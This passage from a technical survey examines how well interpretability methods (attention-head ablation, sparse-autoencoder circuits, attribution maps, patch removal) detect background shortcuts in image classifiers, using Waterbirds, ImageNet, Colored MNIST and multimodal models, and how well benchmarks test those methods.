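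Ablating ten components produced only small gains in Swin and MaxViT, which Balasubramanian and colleagues divide into 134 and 156 components, compared with 65 for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2. They also found that single components in Swin and MaxViT respond only weakly to any feature, but several together can encode one well. The remaining components probably still carried much of the background information. The experiment did not ablate ten random components as a control, so we can't tell how much of any gain would have occurred anyway.

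### Responding to the background and linking it to the answer

Yeo and colleagues' method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds the heads without text labels. It uses images in which the bird and background don't match, and records which heads contribute most to the choice between the classes. Heads that matter more when CLIP is wrong than when it is right count as carrying the shortcut, and those with the opposite pattern count as carrying the class.

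The method then ablates the shortcut heads and strengthens the class heads along directions that correspond to text descriptions of how waterbirds and landbirds differ. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Change | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Ablate the shortcut heads | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Strengthen the class heads | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
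| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

The full method gains 30 points on ViT-L, while ablation alone gains 7 and strengthening the class heads alone gains 28. Strengthening those heads can improve accuracy by giving the bird more influence without reducing the background's influence, so most of the gain isn't evidence that the method found the parts that carry the shortcut. The random control doesn't show what random ablation would do by itself. Accuracy fell far below that of the unchanged model, but perhaps because strengthening the wrong heads did damage.

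Finding the heads also depends on the images where bird and background disagree. On a waterbird in front of water, both class heads and shortcut heads contribute to a "waterbird" prediction, so their contributions are hard to tell apart. When Yeo and colleagues searched the whole dataset, the method failed to distinguish the two kinds of head in ViT-B, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 15.0%. ViT-H was much less sensitive and still reached 69.3%.

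Yeo and colleagues also had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, and looked for the heads that contributed most to correct answers. These were different heads from the ones that had misled CLIP about the birds. Ablating these background heads lowered accuracy on the background task much more than ablating the original shortcut heads did. Yeo and colleagues conclude that some heads encode the background, while others encode the association between the background and the bird class.

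The sum over heads suggests a simpler way to describe this. Let $\delta_h$ be the average change in head $h$'s contribution when the same birds move from land to water, and $\delta_r$ the change in everything else. The background effect is then

$$E_{\text{background}} = \sum_h w \cdot \delta_h + w \cdot \delta_r$$

A large $\delta_h$ affects the answer directly only if it points along $w$, as with the representation as a whole. Changing the task to background classification changes $w$, so different heads can rank highest even if none of them has a special role in linking scenery to birds. A label such as "location" describes the head's response but doesn't specify how much that response affects the answer.

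Results on CounterAnimal support this caution. The dataset contains real photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Yeo and colleagues reused the shortcut heads found on Waterbirds, and their full method raised accuracy on the uncommon surroundings by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Ablating the location heads chosen with TextSpan lowered that accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points and widened the gap between common and uncommon surroundings in all three models. With a thousand possible classes, information about location may help rule out wrong answers even when the surroundings are unusual.

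### Single neurons and fitted combinations

A head's contribution has hundreds of dimensions, so it can carry several features. Single neurons are smaller, but they often mix features too. In an earlier test, Darbinyan and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% by keeping only the neurons of a frozen ResNet-50 that responded mostly to the bird.

They chose the neurons by making an Integrated Gradients map $a_i$ for each neuron $i$ and comparing the average score per pixel on and off the bird:

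$$s_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{bird pixels}} |a_i| - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{background pixels}} |a_i|$$

They averaged $s_i$ over the training images and trained a linear classifier on the neurons with the highest values. Per-pixel averages keep the background's larger area from determining the result.

Keeping fewer neurons might help by itself, because a classifier with fewer inputs is less able to fit accidents of the training data. Darbinyan and colleagues controlled for this by multiplying the representation by a random rotation matrix, which keeps all the information but spreads it over new axes, and then choosing the best axes by the same score. With 300 rotated axes, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, below the 60.2% for all the original neurons. The gain therefore depends on using the network's own neurons, not just on using fewer inputs. A second network, RegNetY, showed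 a similar pattern.

Keeping the neurons with the highest scores made DINOv2's results worse, and rotation made much less difference than in ResNet-50. The scores also varied less from neuron to neuron, so probably few neurons responded mainly to either the bird or the scenery. A search over single neurons would find no "background neuron" in such a network, even if the network as a whole encodes the background clearly.

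Darbinyan and colleagues then used the background labels to learn better units. A linear network splits the representation into one part that predicts the bird class, one that predicts the background and one that holds the rest. They trained it to predict both labels and to let a second linear network rebuild the original representation, and they penalised statistical dependence between the class and background parts. They weighted all groups equally because bird and background would otherwise be correlated and hard to separate.

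For ResNet-50, a classifier on the class part alone reached 78.7%. Keeping only the 20 directions along which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%. A linear classifier trained on balanced data reached 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the fitted combinations recovered nearly all that a linear classifier could get from this representation. Choosing single neurons recovered about a third of the possible improvement. A method that identifies components should be compared with such a fit to show how much of the shortcut those components miss.

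### Learned features connected into circuits

The head experiments change only what a head adds directly to the final sum. Later layers still receive the head's original output, so information about the background can still affect the answer through them. In principle, a circuit includes these indirect paths.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features. It trains one autoencoder on the running total after each layer and draws connections between the features of neighbouring layers. To estimate how much a feature $u$ influences the answer through a later feature $d$, it calculates

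$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the class and $u'$ is the feature's median activity over the dataset. The product approximates the change in the score if the feature's activity went from its median to its present value and the effect passed only through $d$. The search for a circuit works backwards:

1. In the last layer, choose the $k$ features with the greatest influence on the class score.
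2. In the layer before, choose the $k$ features with the strongest connections to those already chosen.
3. Repeat until the first layer.

The paper tests the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images with three measures. Faithfulness is the share of the model's class score that remains when only the circuit is active. Removal loss is the share of the score lost when only the circuit is ablated. Causality is the average drop in the activity of the circuit's later features when its features in an earlier layer are ablated. The table gives all three as percentages, averaged over circuits of different sizes, with randomly chosen features for comparison.

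| Model | Faithfulness: random | Faithfulness: found | Removal loss: random | Removal loss: found | Causality: random | Causality: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 30.2 | 94.1 | 78.1 | 99.6 | 35.6 | 54.5 |
| DINOv2 | 27.5 | 85.1 | 90.1 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 54.8 |
| CLIP | 27.0 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 99.7 | 31.1 | 53.8 |

Removing random features lowered the score by between 78% and 90%, nearly as much as removing the circuit. A large drop after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a method found the right features. Faithfulness distinguishes the circuit from random features much better, because random features can't reproduce the score by themselves.

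*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tests for shortcuts on ImageNet rather than Waterbirds. It uses seven classes in which earlier work had found that the network relies on something other than the object, such as "freight car", where many training photographs show graffiti. For each class, it takes the circuit for a single image and looks for the shortcut among its features. The freight-car circuit has a late feature for freight cars that receives input from features for graffiti, containers and wheels. Ablating the shortcut feature lowered overall ImageNet accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

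The paper then measures how well the class score separates real examples of the class from images that contain only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an existing repair method that uses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. One feature from one image thus gave about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement, which suggests that the same feature responds to graffiti in many images.

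The result is limited as a test of discovery because the researchers already knew that these classes had shortcuts, which gave them reason to pick out graffiti over containers or wheels. The main comparison also lacks a random-feature control. Ablating the wheel feature would be a better control than ablating a random one, since losing wheels should not improve the separation between freight cars and bare graffiti.

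The autoencoders also miss some of each layer's activity. The paper accepts an autoencoder for a layer if it leaves less than 15% of the variation in activity unexplained. The circuits include the unexplained part as an error term, which can influence the output but has no interpretation. If an autoencoder represents a shortcut poorly, the shortcut could affect the output through the error term without appearing as a recognizable feature.

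### Editing concepts in a Waterbirds image

*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents ViSAE, which applies learned features to Waterbirds. ViSAE matches the features of a sparse autoencoder to a list of named concepts, from colours and edges to objects and scenes. To trace a circuit, it sets one concept to zero in a layer, rebuilds the layer's activity, runs the next layer and records which concepts weaken there.

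Li and colleagues illustrate the editing with a waterbird on land, which the model misclassifies as a landbird. The table shows the effect of changing the two land concepts while leaving "bird" at 7.09 and "water" at 3.90.

| "Tree" | "Rock" | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53 | 2.46 | Landbird | 54% |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | Landbird | 94% |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | Waterbird | 89% |

Changing the concepts in both directions is more informative than ablation alone, because general damage to the representation wouldn't easily move the answer both ways. In log-odds, raising the two concepts by a total of 5.0 moved the answer 2.6 towards "landbird", and lowering them by the same total moved it 2.3 towards "waterbird". So their effect seems steady over this range.

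This is still one image, and it started close to the threshold, where a modest change is enough to reverse the prediction. It is also odd that "water" is active for a bird on land. The scenery may include some water, or the feature may respond partly to the bird itself. If it responds to the bird, removing "water" as a background concept would also remove evidence for the correct class. Repeating the test on all the waterbirds on land, and comparing the results with those of equally large changes to unrelated concepts, would show how well the example generalises.

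ViSAE can also group errors by cause. Li and colleagues compare the concepts in correctly and wrongly classified images from 38 classes, with about 1,900 failures in all, and sort the classes into seven kinds of failure, including background shortcuts. A concept that is more common in the failures is only a candidate cause, but an edit like the one above could test it. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also from 2026, reads concept circuits from vision transformers too.

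### How the comparison image decides what a circuit contains

Every circuit search compares the network's activity on an image with some alternative, which is $u'$ in the formula for $I(u \to d)$. If a feature is equally active in both cases, $u - u'$ is zero and the search leaves the feature out, however much the network relies on it.

Vi-CD, the method of Żukowska and colleagues, searches for connections by comparing each image with a copy that has only the object removed. Both images keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information hardly change between the two runs, and the search leaves them out. This is sensible for finding out how a network recognises an object, but the resulting circuit for a waterbird could contain nothing about water even if the network uses water to classify the bird.

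A toy model shows how much depends on the choice. Let the bird feature be 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 if there is no bird, and let the background feature be 1 for water and −1 for land. The score for "waterbird" is three times the bird feature plus twice the background feature. For a waterbird on water, the changes in score due to each feature are:

| Compared with | Bird | Background |
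|---|---|---|
| The same scene without the bird | 3 | 0 |
| The same bird on land | 0 | 4 |
| The median of the training set | 6 | 4 |

All three rows use the same network. Removing the bird yields a circuit for the bird, and swapping the scenery yields a circuit for the background. Most training images show landbirds and most show land, so the training-set median is −1 for both features, and a comparison with the median includes both.

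Measuring a feature's influence relative to its median activity can also miss the shortcut. About 74% of the Waterbirds training images have a land background, so a feature for land has a high median activity. In a typical image of a landbird in a forest, the feature would be close to its median and have almost no measured influence, even though the forest helps the network answer "landbird". On ImageNet, most features are probably inactive in most images, so the problem should be smaller there. For Waterbirds, pasting the same bird onto several backgrounds is safer.

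The choice of comparison is separate from whether the data contain exceptions to the shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model classifier trained without any exceptions. It had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data all the professors were men and all the nurses women. Their procedure, SHIFT, finds the sparse features that most affect the classifier, then ablates those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. On biographies with balanced genders, the edited classifier was much better at identifying professions and relied much less on gender. Ablating random features changed almost nothing.

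Yeo and colleagues need images where bird and background don't match to find the relevant attention heads. SHIFT needs a person who understands the task and what the features respond to. A similar procedure might therefore work on Waterbirds-100, where bird and background always match and group DRO has no exceptions to learn from. A person could easily reject a feature that responds to forests, but one that responds to both wet feathers and waves would be harder to judge.

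### What a rise in accuracy can prove

Worst-group accuracy can rise even if the model relies on the background as much as before. Suppose a positive logit means "waterbird", and the model gives a waterbird 3 on water and −1 on land, and a landbird −3 on water and −7 on land. Only the waterbird on land is misclassified. Adding 2 to every logit makes all four classifications correct, but moving a bird from land to water still raises the logit by 4. An ablation can cause such a shift if its replacement values come from other images. For example, a head's average contribution on ImageNet may favour "waterbird" more than its average on Waterbirds does.

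The group accuracies from Balasubramanian and colleagues largely rule this out for their six models. In general, the most direct check is to use the swap to measure the background effect and the bird effect before and after the ablation. If the method found the right components, the background effect should fall towards zero and the bird effect should stay about the same. The sum over heads also allows a finer check, in which a tester ranks the heads by how much their direct contributions change when only the background changes, then compares that ranking with the heads the method chose.

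Comparing the components a method picks with random ones tests whether the choice matters. The random components should match the chosen ones in number and roughly in the size of their effect. In CLIP, random heads from early layers would be an easy control to beat, because hardly any of their output reaches the answer directly.

A direction fitted with background labels tests how much the named components miss. If $\hat{\delta}$ is a vector of length 1 along the average difference between birds on water and the same birds on land, the tester can remove it from the representation $z$:

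$$z' = z - (z \cdot \hat{\delta})\,\hat{\delta}$$

For a linear classifier applied to $z'$, the average background effect on those birds is exactly zero. If using $z'$ narrows the gap between groups much more than ablating the named heads does, those heads carry only part of the shortcut.

The table shows which controls each study includes in its main experiments on shortcuts.

| Study | Images | Random control | Fit with background labels | Swap |
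|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Waterbirds | Best of five draws | No | No |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Waterbirds, rebuilt | No | No | No |
| Yeo and colleagues | Waterbirds | Only together with strengthened class features | No | No |
| Darbinyan and colleagues | Waterbirds | Rotated axes | Yes | No |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | ImageNet | Only for faithfulness, removal and causality | No | No |

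None of them ran the swap, although Waterbirds makes it easy. The swap would be particularly useful for CLIP, because nobody set its reliance on the background in advance.

Even with all these controls, several answers may fit the data equally well. Suppose four heads contribute 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to a background effect of 2.8. Ablating the heads with 1.0 and 0.4 removes half of the effect, and so does ablating the other two. The pairs share no heads, but ablating either one could improve worst-group accuracy by about the same amount. A paper that tested only one pair could easily present it as the place where the network stores background information.

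In CLIP ViT-B, ablating the heads chosen with TextSpan gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.3%, and ablating those chosen by Yeo and colleagues gave 62.5%. The selection rules are very different, but the accuracies are too close to favour either set of heads. In ViT-L, ablating the TextSpan heads gave an accuracy 10 points higher, so how the rules compare can depend on the model.

Circuits have the same problem. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares its search with an older rule that ranks features by their influence on all later features, not only on those already in the circuit. Before a further correction to the gradients, ablating the circuit removed 94.2% of the supervised ViT's score with the older rule and 93.4% with the new one. Faithfulness differed more, at 64.9% with the older rule and 74.2% with the new one. But two circuits could be equally faithful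 if the network computes the same thing by more than one route. Balasubramanian and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in the models trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy reached zero only after more than half of the layers had been ablated, starting from the last.

None of these experiments uses Colored MNIST, although it would suit a circuit study. A red and a green copy of a digit differ only in colour, so a tester can patch activations from one into the other without cutting out part of the image and filling the gap. The overlap of colour and shape, a problem for heat maps, doesn't matter here because the comparison is inside the network. The networks can also be small enough to test every component and many pairs of components directly, rather than estimate their effects from gradients. Such a study could list all the small circuits that account for the effect of colour and show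 how often there is more than one.

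## What a planted shortcut cannot tell us

By swapping the background behind a bird, a tester can measure how much a model relies on it, then check whether an explanation matches the measurement. But a model also uses other features, and a method that detects reliance on the background may still miss shortcuts that nobody planted.

### Features that help without predicting the label

Suppose a blood marker rises in people with a disease, but its normal level also differs between men and women. If the disease is equally common in both, a patient's sex on its own gives no information about who is ill. A model can still use sex to correct the marker and diagnose more accurately. Sex is a suppressor variable here, a feature unrelated to the label that helps a model remove noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding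 and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that many attribution methods wrongly highlight suppressor variables.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a version with two features. Let $s$ be the signal, which here is also the label, and $d$ some unrelated noise:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \hat{y} = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

| Label $s$ | Noise $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
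|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

$x_1$ alone predicts the label unreliably, and $x_2$ alone doesn't predict it at all because it takes the same values for both labels. Together they determine the label exactly. The best predictor weights them 1 and −1, so a gradient map scores them equally.

The noise doesn't have to cancel exactly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the label is 1 or −1 and the two features contain different but correlated noise. For every unit of weight on $x_1$, the best linear predictor puts $-c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ on $x_2$, where $c$ is the correlation and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the paper's illustrative variances (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, that weight is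 −1.01, and using $x_2$ raises accuracy from about 87% to 97%.

To test attribution methods, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. The answer key included only the pixels that the label affected, so any weight on the right half of an attribution map counted as an error.

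Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME and two methods that shuffle one pixel's values at a time had a median AUC of only about 0.6 for telling the correct pixels from the others. SHAP did moderately well. Methods that use the correlations in the data did best, and some were close to perfect.

### Which definition of importance is right?

These scores depend on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence the model's output from features that are statistically associated with the label:

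$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}} = \{\, j : X_j \not\perp Y \,\}$$

Both features in the example influence the output, but only $x_1$ is in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{dep}}$. In their view, an explanation should highlight only features in this set, because people assume that a highlighted feature is related to the label. A doctor who saw "sex" highlighted might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or reject a sound model because it seemed to use an irrelevant feature.

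Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model that subtracts $x_2$ "uses" it. If the noise $d$ rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If an experimenter instead raises $x_2$ by 1 and holds $x_1$ fixed, the output falls by 1, but this breaks a relation that always holds in the data. Deletion tests also break this relation, which is why they give a high score to a map that highlights $x_2$.

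The methods that did best in the experiment also have a problem. The simplest, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ gets a score of zero because $d$ and $s$ are unrelated. But when a classifier is nearly perfect, its output nearly matches the label, so Pattern calculates almost the same association that defines the answer key.

Pattern can also highlight a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a network receives the colours in Colored MNIST but decides by shape alone. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. With both coded as 1 and −1, the covariance between colour and the network's output is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, compared with 1 for shape. Colour would get about a third of shape's score, although changing the colour has no effect on the output.

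Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are important according to both a conventional method and the data. This would correctly remove the colour in that example, but it fails on the confounded version of Colored MNIST, where colour is a suppressor because it helps only in combination with the digit. The best rule relies on colour and fails when the relation between colour and the flipping of labels reverses, so an explanation without colour would omit the cause of the failure.

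The definition based on influence on the output is better for finding out what a model relies on. Wilming and colleagues accept that it can help with debugging but consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data. The data-based definition suits a scientist who wants to know which features are related to a disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that a developer, a doctor and a regulator may need different explanations of the same model.

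A correct heat map can therefore highlight something that isn't a shortcut. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that attribution methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable that affects both the feature and the label. In Waterbirds, the planted background is associated with the label, so it is important under both definitions if the model uses it.

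The background of an ordinary photograph shows how bright the light was, and a model could use that to judge the colour of a bird's feathers. Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a possible suppressor. A model that uses lighting this way has a sensible reason to rely on the background, so a tester would be wrong to treat every highlighted background as a fault. Waterbirds hardly tests this because the bird and the scenery come from different photographs, so the light in the scene reveals little about the light on the bird.

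### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The shortcut in Waterbirds is large, strong and easy to name. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on finding shortcuts after training uses datasets whose features people can easily identify. They searched ImageNet instead, where nobody had planted a shortcut.

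A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in this case, and can process an image with some of them missing. Kang and colleagues removed one patch at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in the correct class fell:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the confidence for the whole image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without patch $k$. They then compared the patches inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object with those outside it. The maximum score divides the largest $\Delta_k$ outside the box by the largest inside. The average score does the same with the means. A score above 1 means that the surroundings had the larger effect by that measure.

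The three models tested share an architecture but were trained differently. One was trained on labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from images without labels. The table gives the mean scores for the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one misclassified.

| Training | Maximum: all correct | Maximum: some wrong | Average: all correct | Average: some wrong |
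|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images tend to have higher scores. This is true of the maximum score, but the average score is lower for misclassified images in two of the three models. The evidence that training matters is stronger, since DINO has the lowest score in every column. DINO also had smaller gaps between backgrounds on Waterbirds than DeiT, a transformer trained on labels.

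Some of the most influential patches outside the boxes covered watermarks. Among correctly classified images, space bar, puck and ping-pong ball had the three highest maximum scores for every model. Each is a small object that usually appears in a distinctive setting, such as a keyboard or an ice rink. "Lakeside" and "alp" also appeared among the top ten for at least one model. These classes are themselves scenery, so a high score for them doesn't indicate a shortcut. Kang and colleagues accept that their scores measure reliance on the area outside the box, which only approximates reliance on shortcuts.

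Small objects also get high maximum scores simply because more patches lie outside their boxes. If patch effects were random, the largest of the 196 would lie outside a 20-patch box 90% of the time, but outside a 140-patch box only 29% of the time. A fairer comparison would use the same number of patches inside and outside the box.

Removing single patches could also miss a shortcut that covers as much of the image as the background in Waterbirds. Suppose a model favours "waterbird" if it detects water anywhere. When 100 patches show water, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. Swapping the background would replace all 100 and show the full effect. A method that finds watermarks may therefore miss background shortcuts, and the reverse is also possible.

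Natural images can contain several shortcuts, so an answer key that lists only one may be incomplete. UrbanCars, an image dataset from 2023, plants two: the scenery behind a car and an object next to it. Its makers found that training methods that reduced reliance on one could increase reliance on the other. A tester who checked only whether the heat map had moved off the scenery would count such a method as a success, even if the map had moved onto the object.

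A test with an obvious planted shortcut is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks with known answers can't cover every realistic case but can provide counterexamples. Guided Backpropagation, for example, outlined a pasted dog whether or not the network used it, which is a good reason to distrust the method on natural images too. SHAP's success with watermarks is much weaker evidence that it would find a faint colour cast, and it did poorly on changes of hue.

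### Traces of cutting and pasting

A pasted bird may have an unnaturally sharp edge, be lit from the wrong side or be too large for the scene. These flaws occur in all four groups of Waterbirds, so they needn't predict the label, but they may still affect a test of explanations. If sharp edges make the birds easier to detect, a network may rely on the scenery less than it would in real photographs, and a heat map that responds to edges may cover the bird only because its outline is sharp.

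A strip of the original photograph, left around the bird when a mask is slightly too wide, would cause more trouble. People usually photograph gulls near water, so the strip around a waterbird would more often contain water, whatever scenery the makers put behind it. This would be a second shortcut, and balancing the test set wouldn't remove it. A swap wouldn't reveal it either, because the strip moves with the bird and its effect would be counted as part of the bird's.

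How much of the original background remains around the edges of the pasted birds in Waterbirds is an open question, but it would be easy to check. A tester could shrink every mask by a few pixels, paste the birds again and compare the model's outputs. Training a classifier only on the leftover strips of background would show whether they predict the label, but this test would need a control for the bird's outline, which the strips follow and which may be enough to identify the species.

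### When benchmarks disagree

Bell and colleagues tested whether the same repair methods work best on different datasets with shortcuts. They compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods and found that accuracy on Waterbirds was negatively correlated with accuracy on NICO++, a set of photographs of everyday objects in different surroundings. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

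They then proposed three criteria for a useful benchmark:

- **Failure of standard training:** a model with standard training should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
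- **Convergent validity:** benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly.

For the last criterion, they compare benchmarks by $K$, their measure of how much the worst group benefits when small groups get more weight in training. They plot each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. If agreement falls steeply as the difference grows, the benchmark scores high on convergent validity. The table gives their results for six benchmarks. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenery, CelebA contains faces, ImageNetBG contains objects with their usual backgrounds, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences.

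| Benchmark | $K$ | Failure of standard training | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds meets all three criteria and ties with Citybirds for the highest convergent validity. Part of its score may come from including Citybirds in the comparison, because Citybirds is a near copy with the same code, group sizes and $K$, and will probably rank the methods similarly. A Waterbirds score calculated without Citybirds would be useful.

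Colored MNIST has the largest accuracy differences in the table but a lower $K$ than Waterbirds. Random label flips may be one reason. The best method reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.1%, which suggests that this version keeps the usual 25% of flipped labels. Even a model that used only shape would then give a low probability to the flipped labels in the worst group, which limits how large $K$ can be.

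The disagreement with NICO++ is less worrying than it appears, because by the criterion of convergent validity, two benchmarks this different should disagree. NICO++ has a $K$ of −0.47, so giving small groups more weight lowered the probability of the correct labels in its worst group. Something other than the shortcut probably makes those images hard, so there is no particular reason to expect a method designed to remove shortcuts to help.

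Which method ranks best isn't very stable either. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0% accuracy, and giving small groups more weight scored 86.7%. The standard error for the smallest test group is about 1.3 points at this accuracy, so the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence that LISA is better.

All of this concerns methods for repairing models. Bell and colleagues didn't compare heat maps or circuits, so their results don't show that Waterbirds ranks explanation methods correctly. But their criteria could be adapted to explanation methods. A swap would show whether the trained model relies on the shortcut, and the scores would have to distinguish good explanation methods from bad ones. Datasets with similar shortcuts should rank the methods similarly. $K$ would be a poor measure of similarity here, because the best heat map method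 for watermarks wasn't the best for large pasted objects.

### Models that never saw the planted pairing

Like CLIP, large multimodal models such as Qwen3-VL haven't learned the task from the planted pairing. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on Waterbirds. They listed the kinds of birds that count as waterbirds in the prompt, then asked whether the image contained one. The table gives accuracies in per cent and the difference between usual and unusual backgrounds in percentage points.

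| Model | Waterbirds: water | Waterbirds: land | Difference | Landbirds: land | Landbirds: water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 13.2 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 46.1 | 99.8 | 77.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 14.4 | 70.9 | 39.0 | 31.9 |

LLaVA tended to answer "no" and Llama "yes", which makes worst-group accuracy hard to interpret. But all three models were more likely to answer "yes" when either class of bird appeared on water, and a general preference for one answer can't explain this effect.

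Hosseini and colleagues warn that the models may make errors because the images are artificial. Pasting alone can't easily explain the differences between groups, since every group contains pasted birds, though a songbird on the open sea may look stranger than one in a forest. The wording of the question may also matter, because some backgrounds contain other birds, so "yes" can be correct even when the pasted bird is a landbird.

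SpurLens looks for natural shortcuts. It uses a language model to suggest objects that often appear with a target, and an object detector to rank real photographs by how clearly they show each object. It then compares the answers for the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. Llama recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual settings such as a warehouse. For each target, Hosseini and colleagues report the object with the largest difference. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised targets 88.0% of the time with these objects present and 67.6% without them.

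Most of the models date from 2024, but Qwen 3.5, from 2026, still had a difference of 10.5 points on the same collection. Choosing the largest of many differences makes the average larger than the difference for a typical object. Hosseini and colleagues checked their results against a random baseline and found that chance doesn't explain them. The photographs also differ in other ways. A hydrant in a street may be larger or easier to see than one in a warehouse, so the comparison gives weaker evidence of reliance than placing the same hydrant in both settings.

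They also removed the image patches that contained the target. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 35.3% of photographs with the associated object and 15.1% of those without it. It also reported the object in 5.5% of completely black images, so some of its "yes" answers didn't depend on the image. The shape of the hole left by the missing patches may also have helped the model guess the object.

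Telling the models which object might mislead them didn't solve the problem. On another set of photographs, the difference for Qwen2-VL was 6.2 points with the normal prompt and 8.1 points with the warning. Roder and Schweighofer had more success on Waterbirds when they told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background. Ignoring the whole background may be easier than discounting one object, but the two experiments also used different models and images.

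As with CLIP, a tester who uses Waterbirds to study explanations of a large multimodal model first has to swap backgrounds to measure how much the model relies on them. It is also hard to obtain a comparison model that hasn't learned the shortcut. Training a ResNet-50 on balanced backgrounds takes little compute, but few testers could retrain a large multimodal model on photographs in which habitats don't predict species.

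### Test beds with a known mechanism

Other test beds give the tester more control over the images or the network. FunnyBirds consists of computer-drawn birds with separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails. To measure the effect of a beak, the tester removes it and draws the scene again, which leaves no hole or cut edge. Repeating this for each part gives a set of reference effects. The network still learns by ordinary training, so its internal mechanism remains unknown. The drawings are also simpler than photographs.

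For circuit methods, Tracr offers much more certainty. It translates a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the tester knows what each component does before running any explanation method. But these weights aren't learned from data, and they may be much tidier than those of an ordinary network. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Their weights are more like those of a normally trained network, although the training still forces each transformer to use the intended circuit. Both use small, well-defined tasks that are very different from classifying photographs of birds.

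| Test bed | What the tester knows | What makes it less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with a swap | Effect of the background on the output | Pasted birds and one dominant shortcut |
| FunnyBirds | Effect of each visible part on the output | Drawn birds |
| Tracr | Function of each component | Weights written by a compiler |
| InterpBench | The circuit each network was trained to follow | Small tasks and a prescribed mechanism |

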